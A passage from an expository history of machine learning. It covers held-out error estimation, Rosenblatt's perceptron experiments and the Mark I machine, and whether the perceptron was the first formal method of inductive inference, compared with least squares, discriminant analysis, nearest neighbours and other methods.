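In practice, people rarely rely on these upper bounds. They keep some labelled examples out of training, then count the classifier's errors on them. This works for any kind of classifier, and the data doesn't have to be separable or have a margin.

The number of examples to hold out depends on how precisely we want to measure the error rate. If the true error rate is p and there are m held-out examples, the measured rate typically differs from p by about √(p(1-p)/m). For p = 10%, this is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. Freund and Schapire's 10,000 test images were therefore enough to show that voting beat using the last weights, but too few to conclude much from the 0.2-point gap between voting and averaging. If a classifier makes no errors on 299 held-out examples, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

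If 900 of the pictures show the same card, they are not independent and must all go in either the training set or the held-out set. Otherwise the test will mostly measure how well the perceptron remembers that card. The held-out pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they do not show how well the classifier will work after someone knocks the camera. Testing that requires new pictures from the place where the classifier will be used.

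Held-out examples stop being a fair test when they are reused to choose between classifiers. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on 100 held-out examples. The best of them will probably get at least 65 right, so someone who reports only that one will seem to have found a method that works, even though it will be right only about half the time on new examples. The same bias builds up more slowly when a researcher adjusts the inputs, the number of passes or the kernel after each look at the test results.

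If the candidate classifiers are fixed in advance, more held-out examples can offset the effect of comparing many of them. A standard inequality shows that about 18,400 held-out examples are enough to measure one classifier's error rate to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 53,000 are enough for 1,000 classifiers at once. This calculation no longer holds when each new candidate depends on how earlier ones did on the same examples. The usual precaution is to split the data into three parts, one for training, one for choosing between versions, and one that nobody looks at until the choice is final.

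Whole research communities face the same problem. Hardt and Recht describe splitting data into training and test sets as an old practice, but date the first widely used shared benchmarks to the late 1980s. Shared test sets let laboratories compare results, but they also led thousands of people to choose their methods using the same held-out examples. A small improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than the same improvement on fresh data.

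## What Rosenblatt built and measured, 1958 to 1962

From the start, Rosenblatt distinguished performance on examples used in training from performance on new ones. In the experiments he analysed in 1958, the experimenter trains the machine, freezes its memory, and then shows it either the same pictures in the same positions or new pictures from the same classes. Rosenblatt calculated the probability of success for each test. He wanted to predict both probabilities from measurable facts about the wiring, such as the number of connections per cell, instead of fitting curves to behaviour as other learning theorists did.

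### The machine of the 1958 paper

The simplified machine in the paper has three layers. Sensory points form a "retina", and each point is on when light falls on it. Each association cell receives signals from a few sensory points at random places on the retina. Excitatory connections add 1 to the cell's input and inhibitory ones subtract 1, and the cell fires if the total reaches its threshold. The response units collect the output of the association cells. The thresholds and the wiring from the retina stay fixed, and learning changes only the "value" of each association cell, which is the weight on its output.

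Each response unit has a source-set, the cells that connect to it. When a picture appears, cells fire in every source-set. The response unit with the strongest input wins and silences the cells outside its source-set. A cell that connects to two response units adds equally to both inputs, so it does not affect which one wins.

The machine spreads what it has learned over the values of many cells and stores no copy of any picture. Rosenblatt therefore expected that removing some cells would slightly weaken everything it had learned instead of erasing one memory. In his 1962 book, he recalled that he had set out to explain this kind of memory, which the psychologist Karl Lashley and others had found in brains.

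### Three ways to strengthen active cells

The three systems that Rosenblatt compared in his 1958 paper strengthen active cells in slightly different ways, without checking for errors, although people often attribute the perceptron rule to that paper.

| System | Each active cell | Each inactive cell in the same source-set | Total value of the source-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | gains 1 | does not change | rises by the number of active cells |
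| Beta | gains an equal share of a fixed amount | does not change | rises by the fixed amount |
| Gamma | gains 1 | loses an equal share of what the active cells gained | does not change |

Suppose a source-set has 100 cells and a picture activates 10 of them. Under alpha, the 10 active cells gain 1 each. Under gamma, they gain the same amount, but each of the other 90 loses 1/9. Under beta, every source-set gains a fixed total, shared among its active cells, so the gain per cell depends on how many are active. If none are active, the total is shared equally among all the cells in the set.

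During training, the experimenter usually switches on the correct response by hand, such as "square" for a picture of a square, and only that response's active cells gain value. Under alpha, a cell's value is then the number of training pictures of its class that activated it. For a new picture, each response's input is the sum of these counts over its active cells, which measures how much the picture overlaps with all the training pictures of that class combined. This is close to adding label times input for every example, a method that failed on logical OR.

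The three systems perform differently when some responses get more training than others. Under alpha, the better-trained response has higher values on average, which biases the system toward it. By Rosenblatt's equations, beta does even worse, because its values keep growing regardless and the large totals amplify small accidental differences. Gamma does best because the total value of each source-set stays constant.

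### Why similar pictures help

Rosenblatt used one approximate formula for the chance of a correct choice between two responses. Apart from a factor for the chance that no relevant cell responds at all, it is the area under the normal curve to the left of

Z = (c₁n + c₂)/√(c₃n² + c₄n)

Here n is the number of training pictures for each response, and the four constants depend on the wiring and the pictures. When Z is 0, the area is one half, which is chance level.

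The constant c₂ measures the advantage a picture has from being in the training set, so it is 0 for new pictures. The constant c₁ measures the help from other pictures of the same class. For random dots with arbitrary labels, c₁ is also 0, so Z is 0 for every new picture and accuracy stays at 0.5. Accuracy on old pictures is above chance at first, but n appears only in the denominator of Z, so it gradually falls toward 0.5 as the machine learns more pictures.

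If each class consists of similar pictures, c₁ is above 0. As n grows, c₂ becomes negligible beside c₁n, and Z approaches c₁/√c₃ for old and new pictures alike, which is why accuracy on both approaches the same limit. Rosenblatt calculated that a machine with several thousand association cells should make hardly any errors in telling squares from circles.

Whether the limit is better than chance depends on three probabilities. Pₐ is the chance that a cell responds to a picture. P₁₁ is the chance that a cell that responds to one picture of class 1 also responds to another of class 1, and P₁₂ is the chance that it also responds to a picture of class 2. Rosenblatt's condition is

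P₁₂ < Pₐ < P₁₁

A cell that responds to one square should be more likely than average to respond to another square, and less likely than average to respond to a circle.

The gamma system shows why Pₐ belongs in the middle. After training on one picture, the active cells have gained 1 and the inactive ones have each lost Pₐ/(1 - Pₐ), which keeps the total unchanged. Now show another picture, and let P be the fraction of its active cells that the training picture also activated. The average change in their values is

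P - (1 - P)Pₐ/(1 - Pₐ) = (P - Pₐ)/(1 - Pₐ)

which is positive if P is above Pₐ and negative if it is below. Under Rosenblatt's condition, training on class 1 therefore strengthens the right response to a class 1 picture, and training on class 2 weakens the wrong one, however many pictures of each class there are.

We can work out the three probabilities for an experiment in the 1962 book. The pictures are 20 horizontal and 20 vertical bars, each four points wide and 20 long, on a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges join. Rosenblatt got the best results with three excitatory connections per cell, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2. Such a cell has an 8.5% chance of responding to any given bar. If it responds to one vertical bar, it has a 14.7% chance of responding to a vertical bar drawn at random, possibly the same one. Its chance of responding to a horizontal bar is still 8.5%,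 because a horizontal and a vertical bar overlap exactly as much as two unrelated pictures of that size would on average.

P₁₂ therefore equals Pₐ instead of being below it, yet the machine learns to tell the bars apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If both classes get equal training, P₁₁ > P₁₂ is enough.

With unequal training, the alpha system fails on the same bars. Suppose 80 of 100 training pictures are horizontal and 20 are vertical. A cell active for a vertical test bar has then gained 20 × 0.147, or about 2.9, towards "vertical" and 80 × 0.085, or about 6.8, towards "horizontal". Rosenblatt's calculated learning curves for 100 cells show accuracy on vertical bars falling as training goes on. In the gamma system, the horizontal bars contribute nothing on average to the response to a vertical bar, so their number does not matter.

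### What "generalization" meant

By 1962 Rosenblatt had become stricter about the word "generalization", reserving "pure generalization" for recognizing a shape that activates none of the sensory points activated by earlier examples of its class. Simple perceptrons cannot do this. If all the training squares and triangles are on the left of the retina, a square on the right overlaps none of them, and the effects of training on the two classes cancel.

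Rosenblatt concluded that these machines recognize a new picture only if their cells respond to it in nearly the same way as to earlier pictures. Having the same shape is not enough. The 1958 result still stands, but it requires training pictures from all over the retina, whereas a person who has learned what a triangle is does not need to see one in every position.

### From reward and punishment to error correction

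In the systems described so far, an active cell can only gain value. Rosenblatt also described a "bivalent" system in which it can also lose value. Positive reinforcement raises the values of active cells if their response is on and lowers them if it is off. Negative reinforcement does the opposite. If the experimenter gives positive reinforcement for right answers and negative reinforcement for wrong ones, the machine can learn by trial and error without anyone forcing its responses.

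This looks like the perceptron rule, but one difference remains. For a single response unit that is on for +1 and off for -1, there are four cases.

| Label | Machine's answer | Reinforcement | Values of active cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | positive | rise |
| +1 | -1 | negative | rise |
| -1 | -1 | positive | fall |
| -1 | +1 | negative | fall |

Each change to the machine's values depends only on the label, so the values end up the same as if the experimenter had forced every response. To get the perceptron rule, the experimenter has to keep punishing wrong answers but stop rewarding right ones.

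In their February 1960 manual for the Mark I, Hay and colleagues gave instructions for both forced learning and an "error correction technique", and advised that error correction generally leads to better learning. For forced learning, they usually preferred a gamma system, which holds the total value constant. For error correction, they told the operator to switch off the units that keep this total constant, which turns the machine into an alpha system that changes only after errors.

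The theorems in the 1962 book explain why that combination worked best. Rosenblatt proved that forced training can miss a solution, and that gamma can miss one even with error correction. Suppose every picture activates its own separate cells, every cell responds to some picture, and all the labels are +1. A solution needs a positive total for each picture, but gamma keeps the sum of all the values at its starting level of zero, so the totals cannot all be positive. Alpha has no such restriction. Gamma's main advantage was compensating for unequal training, which mattered much less with error correction.

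Rosenblatt also studied a version in which a coin toss decides the direction of each correction. If the machine has a finite number of memory states and some sequence of corrections leads to a solution, it will find one with probability 1, because it changes at random until it reaches a solution and then stops. Forced training continues after reaching a solution and can even destroy it. Training is much faster when corrections go in the right direction, though. In a simulation of ten perceptrons learning the bars, all ten were perfect within 300 training pictures when corrections went the right way, but only two were perfect after 2,000 with coin tosses.

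In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt gave the word "alpha" a different meaning: only that all active connections change by the same amount. The training procedure is a separate choice. When Novikoff published his convergence proof in January 1963, he described the rule as the error-correction procedure Rosenblatt had introduced for the alpha-perceptron.

### The computer simulations

The first perceptrons existed only as programs. Rosenblatt reported in 1958 that his laboratory had simulated bivalent systems on an IBM 704 computer and that the results confirmed the theory's main predictions, but he gave no figures. Many of the later experiments with error correction ran on a Burroughs 220 at Cornell University.

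In one of Rosenblatt's experiments, 25 simulated perceptrons, each with 300 association cells, learned to tell horizontal from vertical bars. He found that error correction did considerably better than his theory predicted for forced training. Showing the bars in random order gave faster progress at first, but a fixed order, with all the horizontal bars before the vertical ones, overtook it later.

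Fifteen perceptrons with 300 cells each learned to tell squares from triangles much more slowly than horizontal from vertical bars. Each square or triangle covered 80 of the 400 points and could appear anywhere, which made 800 different pictures, compared with 40 for the bars. Rosenblatt thought learning was slower because there were more pictures and because a square and a triangle can overlap far more than a horizontal and a vertical bar. He also tried taking each cell's connections from one neighbourhood of the retina, as in biological systems, but this changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

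Rosenblatt used an IBM 704 to test what a perceptron learns without a teacher. He showed it the 40 bars in random order, and a gamma rule reinforced whatever answer it gave. After a few hundred pictures its answers were almost completely stable. But every time he repeated the experiment, the perceptron sorted the bars by position rather than direction, putting ten neighbouring horizontal bars and ten neighbouring vertical bars in one class and the rest in the other.

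In 1958 Rosenblatt had reported a more promising result for a version in which values gradually decay. He wrote that this version could discover the difference between two dissimilar classes by itself, and that simulations on an IBM 704 had demonstrated this. By 1962 his general view was that simple perceptrons do not group pictures by similarity unless the environment meets very restrictive conditions.

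### The Mark I

The Mark I had 400 photocells, 512 association cells and eight response units. Each association cell's value was a voltage between -11 and +11 volts, set by a potentiometer, an adjustable resistor turned by a small electric motor. According to Hay and colleagues, the motors turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute at full voltage, so the machine learned slowly.

Erasing its memory was slow too. If the operator only let the voltages decay towards zero, the motors stopped a little too early, and the leftover voltages kept the signs of the old ones. So the operator first drove every voltage negative, which took about ten minutes, then let them all decay for about as long, and finally brought their average to zero.

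John Hay trained the machine to tell the letter E from the letter X. Rosenblatt reports that it reached 100% accuracy even though the experimenter gave the wrong label 30% of the time. This was forced learning with a gamma system, and the result makes sense for a rule that adds up all its training. With 70% of the changes in the right direction and 30% in the wrong one, a net effect of about 40% remains in the right direction. Forced learning had an advantage here over error correction, the method that replaced it, because a perceptron trained by error correction would keep reacting to the wrong labels.

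Hay also tested two perceptrons of 240 cells each on pictures with random noise. Both had been perfect without noise. With noise, one stayed perfect and the other fell to about 75%. Nobody measured the amount of noise carefully, so the experiment shows little beyond the variation in performance from one random wiring to another.

The most detailed results come from a test of whether such a machine could help people search aerial photographs. Murray (1961, *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*) trained the Mark I to respond to one kind of target and then showed it targets and other pictures. The pictures were always upright, but their position in the field of view varied.

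| Target | Targets found | Other pictures mistaken for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes and patterns | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle, among other shapes and patterns | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship, against a background of lines or dots | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a protective earth wall | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

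The perfect scores in the second column are less impressive beside the third, because a machine that responded to every picture would also have found every target. In the letter test, the machine responded to 63 pictures, but only 10 of them were X's. It mistook every E and every O for an X.

Murray reduced the false alarms by showing each picture in four positions and combining the answers. For the cross, they fell from 16 of 60 to 1 of 30. For the circle, they fell from 28 of 60 to 10 of 30, but the machine then found only four of six circles. Training on a few non-targets also seemed to help, even with other non-target shapes, though there were too few tests to be sure.

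The experimenters traced the ships and aircraft and filled in the outlines instead of using real photographs, because the Mark I could not register shades of grey and its 400 photocells would have reduced a photograph to meaningless blotches. They added the background with a second projector. The results show that the machine could pick out some solid silhouettes from clutter, but not that it could recognize objects in an aerial photograph. In a test with a regular grid of dots, like a field of fuel tanks seen from above, it found the grid every time against a light background of dots but only 20% of the time against a dense background of lines.

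### What the newspapers reported

According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, the perceptron was first demonstrated publicly on 7 July 1958 at the United States Weather Bureau in Washington. An IBM 704 simulated it on a very simple image-recognition task. On 13 July, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The press demonstration of the Mark I came almost two years later, on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*, although Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* connects the 1958 headline with that machine.

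Some of the claims went far beyond recognizing pictures. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt the prediction that people could build brains that would reproduce on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. None of the experiments up to 1962 tested anything like this. In his book, Rosenblatt wrote that we can say only that a system acts as if it were conscious, and he left the question of whether it really is conscious to metaphysicians.

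Rosenblatt blamed the press for part of scientists' hostility to perceptrons. He compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also admitted that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, and complained that critics mistook a brain model for an attempt to build useful machines.

Some of the exaggeration came from Rosenblatt himself rather than the press. In an article for general readers that summer, he announced that there would soon be a machine able to recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". In all the successful Mark I trials, a person decided what the machine should learn, and the bars experiment shows how differently a machine could sort pictures without that guidance.

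### The limit he stated himself

Rosenblatt was more careful in his 1958 technical paper. He thought a perceptron could learn fairly complicated instructions about definite objects, such as naming the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right. But he expected commands such as "Name the object left of the square" to be too difficult in general. He compared the perceptron to brain-damaged patients who can respond to concrete things but have trouble with abstractions, and concluded that recognizing relations would need a system "more advanced in principle".

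The difficulty follows from how these machines generalize. "Left of the square" describes many pictures that may have no lit points in common. If two small objects can each be in any of 400 places, there are up to 160,000 arrangements, and training on some of them helps little with others that activate different cells. In 1962 Rosenblatt wrote that a simple perceptron can learn a relation only by rote, one case at a time. His main hope was a machine that would look at one object and then the other, and work out the relation from the shift in attention. He had arguments for how such a machine might work, but hardly any measurements.

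## Was it the first formal method of inductive inference?

People usually trace machine learning in its modern sense to Rosenblatt, according to Fradkov (2020), in *Early History of Machine Learning*. A stronger claim is that the perceptron was the first formal method of inductive inference. One earlier method would refute it. A formal method is explicit and open to proof, and a method of induction also has to get from observed cases to new ones without a known probability law. This gives a reader five tests:

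1. Does the method start from a finite list of observed cases?
2. Does it produce a rule that gives answers for new cases?
3. Is it an explicit procedure?
4. Does it work without a known probability law for the data?
5. Has someone proved a theorem about it?

The test about probability separates induction from calculation. Suppose we know that petal lengths in two equally common species follow normal curves with the same spread, centred on 2 cm and 4 cm. The best cut-off is then 3 cm, which we can calculate without measuring any flowers. If we don't know the centres, we have to estimate them from measured flowers, and that step is inductive.

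### The case for the perceptron

Vapnik (1995), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on statistical learning theory, divides the history of the learning problem into four periods, starting with the construction of the first learning machines. Statisticians had a method for sorting cases into classes long before then. It was called discriminant analysis, and the British statistician R. A. Fisher introduced it in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936). Vapnik responds in a note that discriminant analysis in the 1930s built its decision rule from given probability distributions. He says that estimating the rule from examples, which he calls the problem of inductive inference, "happened later, after Rosenblatt's work". He does not credit Rosenblatt with discovering the problem, and wrote in 2005 that philosophers began discussing it more than two thousand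 years ago.

In Glass Bead's *Machines that Morph Logic*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli contrasts symbolic AI, which tried to automate deduction, with Rosenblatt's networks, which automated statistical induction. Machines that read printed letters already existed in the 1950s. In Pasquinelli's view, the perceptron was new because it learned to recognize shapes by building up one statistical record instead of storing a separate template for each. Pasquinelli also quotes Rosenblatt's prediction, in a 1957 report, that such devices would eventually solve problems "through inductive Logic". Pasquinelli's claim is about automation, so an inductive method that people had long carried out by hand would not contradict it.

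The perceptron rule passes all five tests, and it passes the fifth because of the convergence theorem. The relevant date for comparing it with its rivals is about 1960, because the machines in the 1958 paper mostly learned without checking for errors.

Most people want to know how likely an inductive method is to make an error on the next example, and that theorem does not tell them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis later proved a theorem about that likelihood. According to *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015), the pair began in 1962 without any statistics. They hoped that a teacher who chose examples well could rule out all but one of N candidate rules with about log N examples, much as a few weighings can find one counterfeit coin among many. Then they found a case that needs N - 1 examples, because each example rules out at most one candidate.

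In March 1963 they turned to probability. Suppose the machine picks one of N rules because it makes no errors on m independent examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction κ of the time gets all m right with a probability of at most (1 - κ)ᵐ. The chance that any such rule passes is therefore at most

N(1 - κ)ᵐ

For inputs of 0 or 1, N is finite because a weighted sum can split the possible inputs in only finitely many ways. Their estimate of N for 400 sensors implies that a perceptron needs about a million pictures before we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10%. The argument from VC dimension, which came three years later, lowers this to about 80,000.

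Many of their colleagues thought the factor N was unnecessary, since the probability (1 - κ)ᵐ holds for every bad rule and so must hold for the chosen one. Chervonenkis replied in 1965 by comparing the search for the best rule to going to a venereal clinic. A person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but a person met at the clinic is much more likely to have it.

A paper by the same two researchers is also evidence that the convergence theorem spread slowly. In *On a Class of Perceptrons* (1964), which they submitted in February 1963, Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote that earlier training methods were not guaranteed to find suitable weights even when such weights existed. Rosenblatt's group had proved such a guarantee by then, so the news had presumably not reached Moscow. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method looked for the weights with the largest margin, an idea that later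 became the support vector machine.

### Older ways of predicting from a record

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for the chance that an event will happen again. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance for the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Under this rule, called the rule of succession, bread that has nourished people ten times out of ten has an 11/12 chance of doing so next time. Laplace treated the unknown chance p as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, weighted each value by how well it fits the record, and took the average. For ten successes in ten trials, that is the integral of p¹¹ divided by the integral of p¹⁰, or (1/12)/(1/11).

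The rule of succession is a formal method of induction in any ordinary sense, but it assumes a probability law for p. It also cannot carry experience from one kind of case to another. If we kept a separate record for every possible picture on the 400-sensor grid, any picture we had not seen before would get a probability of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, however many similar pictures we had seen.

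Least squares does use past cases to predict new ones. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss published it in 1809 and said he had used it since 1795. The University of Bristol's *Further Reading*, a guide that accompanies a textbook on support vector machines, traces the statistical study of learning from data back to Gauss. The method chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. If measurements at hours 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 3 and 7, the best line is y = 2.5x - 1, which misses them by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and predicts 9 for hour 4.

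In the 1820s Gauss proved that least squares has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the measurements. The proof requires the measurement errors to average zero, have equal spread and be uncorrelated, but the shape of their distribution can be unknown. Least squares therefore met all five tests more than a century before the perceptron. The only argument left for calling the perceptron first is that predicting a number is a different task from choosing a class.

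The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to turn induction into a branch of logic in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). A small case shows how this works. Two loaves can each be nourishing or not, which gives four possible descriptions of the pair. If each description has a weight of 1/4, finding that the first loaf is nourishing leaves the chance for the second at one half, so we learn nothing. Carnap instead gave equal weight to the number of nourishing loaves. None, one and two each get 1/3, and the two ways of having exactly one share their third. After the first loaf turns out to be nourishing, the chance for the second is

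(1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

which agrees with Laplace. Equal weights on the full descriptions are also what made learning impossible in the no-free-lunch example with the bowls of oatmeal.

Carnap's method is explicit for simple formal languages, and he proved theorems about it. But someone has to choose the weights before seeing any data, and in 1952 Carnap described an infinite range of possible choices. The method also measures how well the evidence supports a hypothesis that someone has already written down, and does not search for hypotheses itself.

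### Fisher's irises

Vapnik's remark about Fisher is easy to check. The 1936 paper used four measurements, the length and width of the sepals and petals, on 50 flowers from each of three species of iris. For two species, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the average of each measurement in each species, and take the differences between the species.
2. Calculate how much each measurement varies within the species, and how the measurements vary together.
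3. Find the weights for which the difference between the species' average weighted sums is as large as possible compared with the spread within each species.
4. Choose a cut-off, usually halfway between the two averages.

The OR examples can stand in for the flowers. The three points labelled +1 have an average of (2/3, 2/3), and the only point labelled -1 is (0,0), so both differences are 2/3. Within the classes, the squared deviations add up to 2/3 for each input, and the products of the deviations add up to -1/3. The weights b₁ and b₂ then have to satisfy

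(2/3)b₁ - (1/3)b₂ = 2/3

-(1/3)b₁ + (2/3)b₂ = 2/3

The solution is b₁ = b₂ = 2, the same two weights that the perceptron rule reached after nine corrections. The weighted sums of the four examples are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the halfway cut-off of 4/3 classifies them all correctly.

This calculation uses no probability distribution. It starts from examples and produces a rule. Radhakrishna (1964), in *Discrimination analysis in medicine*, describes applying the rule to new flowers by calculating the weighted sum for each one and assigning it to a species accordingly.

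In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, Fisher (1938) showed that assigning a different number to each class and fitting those numbers by least squares gives the same weights, apart from a constant factor. He also asked how much the result could have been affected by chance in the sample. For *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor*, whose average weighted sums are about ten standard deviations apart, his test rejects any proposed alternative whose correlation with the estimated function is below about 0.998. Fisher was therefore analysing the uncertainty in a rule estimated from examples, which on Vapnik's account nobody did until after Rosenblatt.

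Vapnik's description fits some work of the period. In 1939 the statistician B. L. Welch derived the best rule for classes with known distributions. Fisher's significance test also assumes that the measurements follow normal distributions, although his method of calculating the weights does not. Vapnik could also fairly object that Fisher proved nothing about the error rate on new flowers, but by 1960 nobody had proved a bound on the perceptron's chance of an error on a new example either.

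Fisher's method lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee of classifying every training example correctly when the examples are separable. Suppose each example is a single measurement, with one labelled -1 at 0 and two labelled +1 at 1 and 9. The class averages are 0 and 5, so the halfway cut-off is 2.5, which misclassifies the example at 1. The perceptron rule would keep correcting until all three were right.

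In 1951 Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a classifier without weights that assigns a new case by majority vote among the k labelled examples nearest to it. They proved that as the number of examples grows, the error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve, provided that k also grows, but more slowly. The distributions must be reasonably smooth, but they don't need to be known. This method, now called nearest neighbours, is the strongest counterexample to the claim because it passes all five tests and is also a classifier.

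### Solving inequalities in 1954

Another rival, from numerical mathematics, is close in form to the perceptron rule. *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities* (Motzkin and Schoenberg, 1954) describes a way to find a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The method starts at any point, finds the inequality that the current point is furthest from satisfying, and moves the point straight towards that inequality's boundary. A number λ between 0 and 2 sets the length of the move. With λ = 1 the point lands on the boundary, and with λ = 2 it lands at its mirror image on the other side.

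Training a perceptron is a problem of this type. If we require y(w·x) to be at least 1 for every example, each move is

w ← w + λ(1 - y(w·x))yx/|x|²

The table shows the run for OR from zero weights with λ = 2, taking the earlier example when two are equally far off.

| Step | Example | Label | y(w·x) before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0,0) | -1 | 0 | (-2,0,0) |
| 2 | (1,0,1) | +1 | -2 | (1,0,3) |
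| 3 | (1,0,0) | -1 | -1 | (-3,0,3) |
| 4 | (1,1,0) | +1 | -3 | (1,4,3) |
| 5 | (1,0,0) | -1 | -1 | (-3,4,3) |
| 6 | (1,0,1) | +1 | 0 | (-2,4,4) |

After six steps every example meets its requirement, and the weights define the same line as the perceptron's (-1,2,2).

In work presented in September 1952, Motzkin and Schoenberg proved that the method with λ = 2 always stops after finitely many steps, provided that the set of solutions has some volume. Each reflection keeps the moving point at least as close as before to every solution, so an endless run would have to converge to a single point. But late in such a run, every mirror would have to pass through that point, so the reflections would leave the distance to it unchanged and the run could never get any closer. For smaller λ, Agmon had shown in *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities* (1954) that the run either stops or converges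 to a point on the boundary of the solutions.

*A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility* (2016) treats the perceptron as a member of this family and notes that researchers have rediscovered some of the family's results several times. But the relaxation method checks every inequality before each move and adjusts the length of the move to the size of the violation, while the perceptron rule does neither.

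Whether the method counts as induction depends more on its purpose. Agmon had numerical problems such as linear programming in mind, and neither paper discusses labels or new cases. Finding numbers that satisfy a given list of inequalities is deduction, since anyone can check the answer against the list. It becomes induction when someone treats the inequalities as observed examples and applies the solution to an example outside the list. The 1954 papers have priority for a finite stopping theorem, but they did not offer a method of inductive inference.

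### Solomonoff's machine and Samuel's program

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff set out to mechanize induction. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) describes a machine that learns arithmetic from correctly worked examples. He circulated the paper at the Dartmouth summer workshop where artificial intelligence got its name. Each example is a small array of symbols. In some, an equals sign precedes a row of binary digits, and the same digits appear below. In others, a different sign precedes the row, and the digits below have 0s and 1s swapped. The machine then gets an array with missing digits and has to fill them in.

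The machine predicts with small patterns of symbols. One pattern amounts to the rule that a 1 directly after an equals sign always has another 1 below it. The machine records how often each pattern has held and whether it has ever failed. It keeps the useful patterns, combines them into new ones, and tests those. Solomonoff thought the hard part was finding combinations that are likely to be useful.

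History of Information's *Solomonoff Publishes the First Paper on Machine Learning* gives priority to the 1957 version of this work, while others give it to Rosenblatt. That version was certainly published before the 1958 perceptron paper. But Solomonoff wrote that he had described the machine in "almost sufficient detail" for programming, and that it could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. He later added a note about very important difficulties with the model. There was no theorem, so the machine clearly fails one test and narrowly fails another.

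His later theory is formal in a much stronger sense. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) dates the theory's central idea, algorithmic probability, to 1960, and the full account followed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964). The theory considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of all these programs according to their weights.

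No computer can calculate the weights exactly, because that would require knowing which programs run forever without producing the data. The theory therefore defines an ideal for induction that any usable procedure has to approximate. Solomonoff admits in his 1964 abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results. In 1978 he proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a law that a computer could calculate. The title of the 1964 paper is closer to the wording of the priority claim than anything of Rosenblatt's, but the theory is no older than the perceptron rule.

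By 1955, Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned from its own games, and he published a full account in 1959. The program scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It also looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. If the two results differed, it changed the weights to bring the score of the present position closer to the look-ahead result. Samuel reported that in eight to ten hours a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

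Samuel's program learned from errors by adjusting weights, and it ran on a computer before any perceptron did, which weakens Pasquinelli's version of the claim too. But the program had no outside labels and measured its errors against its own estimates. Samuel also had no proof that the weights would settle or that play would improve. The University of Bristol counts the program as an early example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions.

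### The scores

| Method | Date of the rule | Finite examples | Answers new cases | Explicit procedure | No known probability law | Theorem and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 1774 | yes | yes, as a probability | yes | no | exact if all chances are equally likely, 1774 |
| Least squares | 1805 | yes | yes, as a number | yes | yes | smallest variance, 1820s |
| Discriminant analysis | 1936 | yes | yes | yes | yes, for the weights | significance tests for normal data, 1930s |
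| Carnap's inductive logic | 1950 | yes | yes, as a probability | in simple languages | no | follows from the chosen weights, 1950 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1951 | yes | yes | yes | yes | error approaches the minimum, 1951 |
| Relaxation method | 1954 | inequalities only | not as published | yes | yes | stops after finitely many steps, 1954 |
| Checkers program | 1955 | game positions without labels | yes | yes | yes | none |
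| Inductive inference machine | 1956 | yes | yes | almost | yes | none |
| Perceptron rule | about 1960 | yes | yes | yes | yes | finitely many errors if separable, 1960 to 1962 |
| Algorithmic probability | 1960 to 1964 | yes | yes, as a probability | no | yes | predictions converge, 1978 |

The broad claim is false. Least squares and nearest neighbours met every requirement earlier, and so did discriminant analysis if a significance test counts as a theorem. If we drop the requirement about probability, Laplace came first, which is earlier still.

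More narrowly, the perceptron rule was an early procedure for learning a classifier by correcting errors, with a proof that it makes only finitely many errors on separable examples. It may well have been the first such procedure. Limiting the claim to classification excludes least squares. Requiring the procedure to learn by correcting its errors excludes discriminant analysis and nearest neighbours, which use all the examples whether or not the current rule gets them right. Requiring a proof that the errors come to an end excludes Samuel's program. The relaxation method has such a proof, but nobody had presented it as a way of learning to classify. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a related rule in 1960, but theirs also changes the weights after right answers.

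Being first in this narrower sense is a modest distinction, because almost any method can be the first of its kind given enough conditions. These conditions are at least natural, because people still study the rule for the same two properties, its correction of errors and the limit on how many it makes.

### Rosenblatt's own aim

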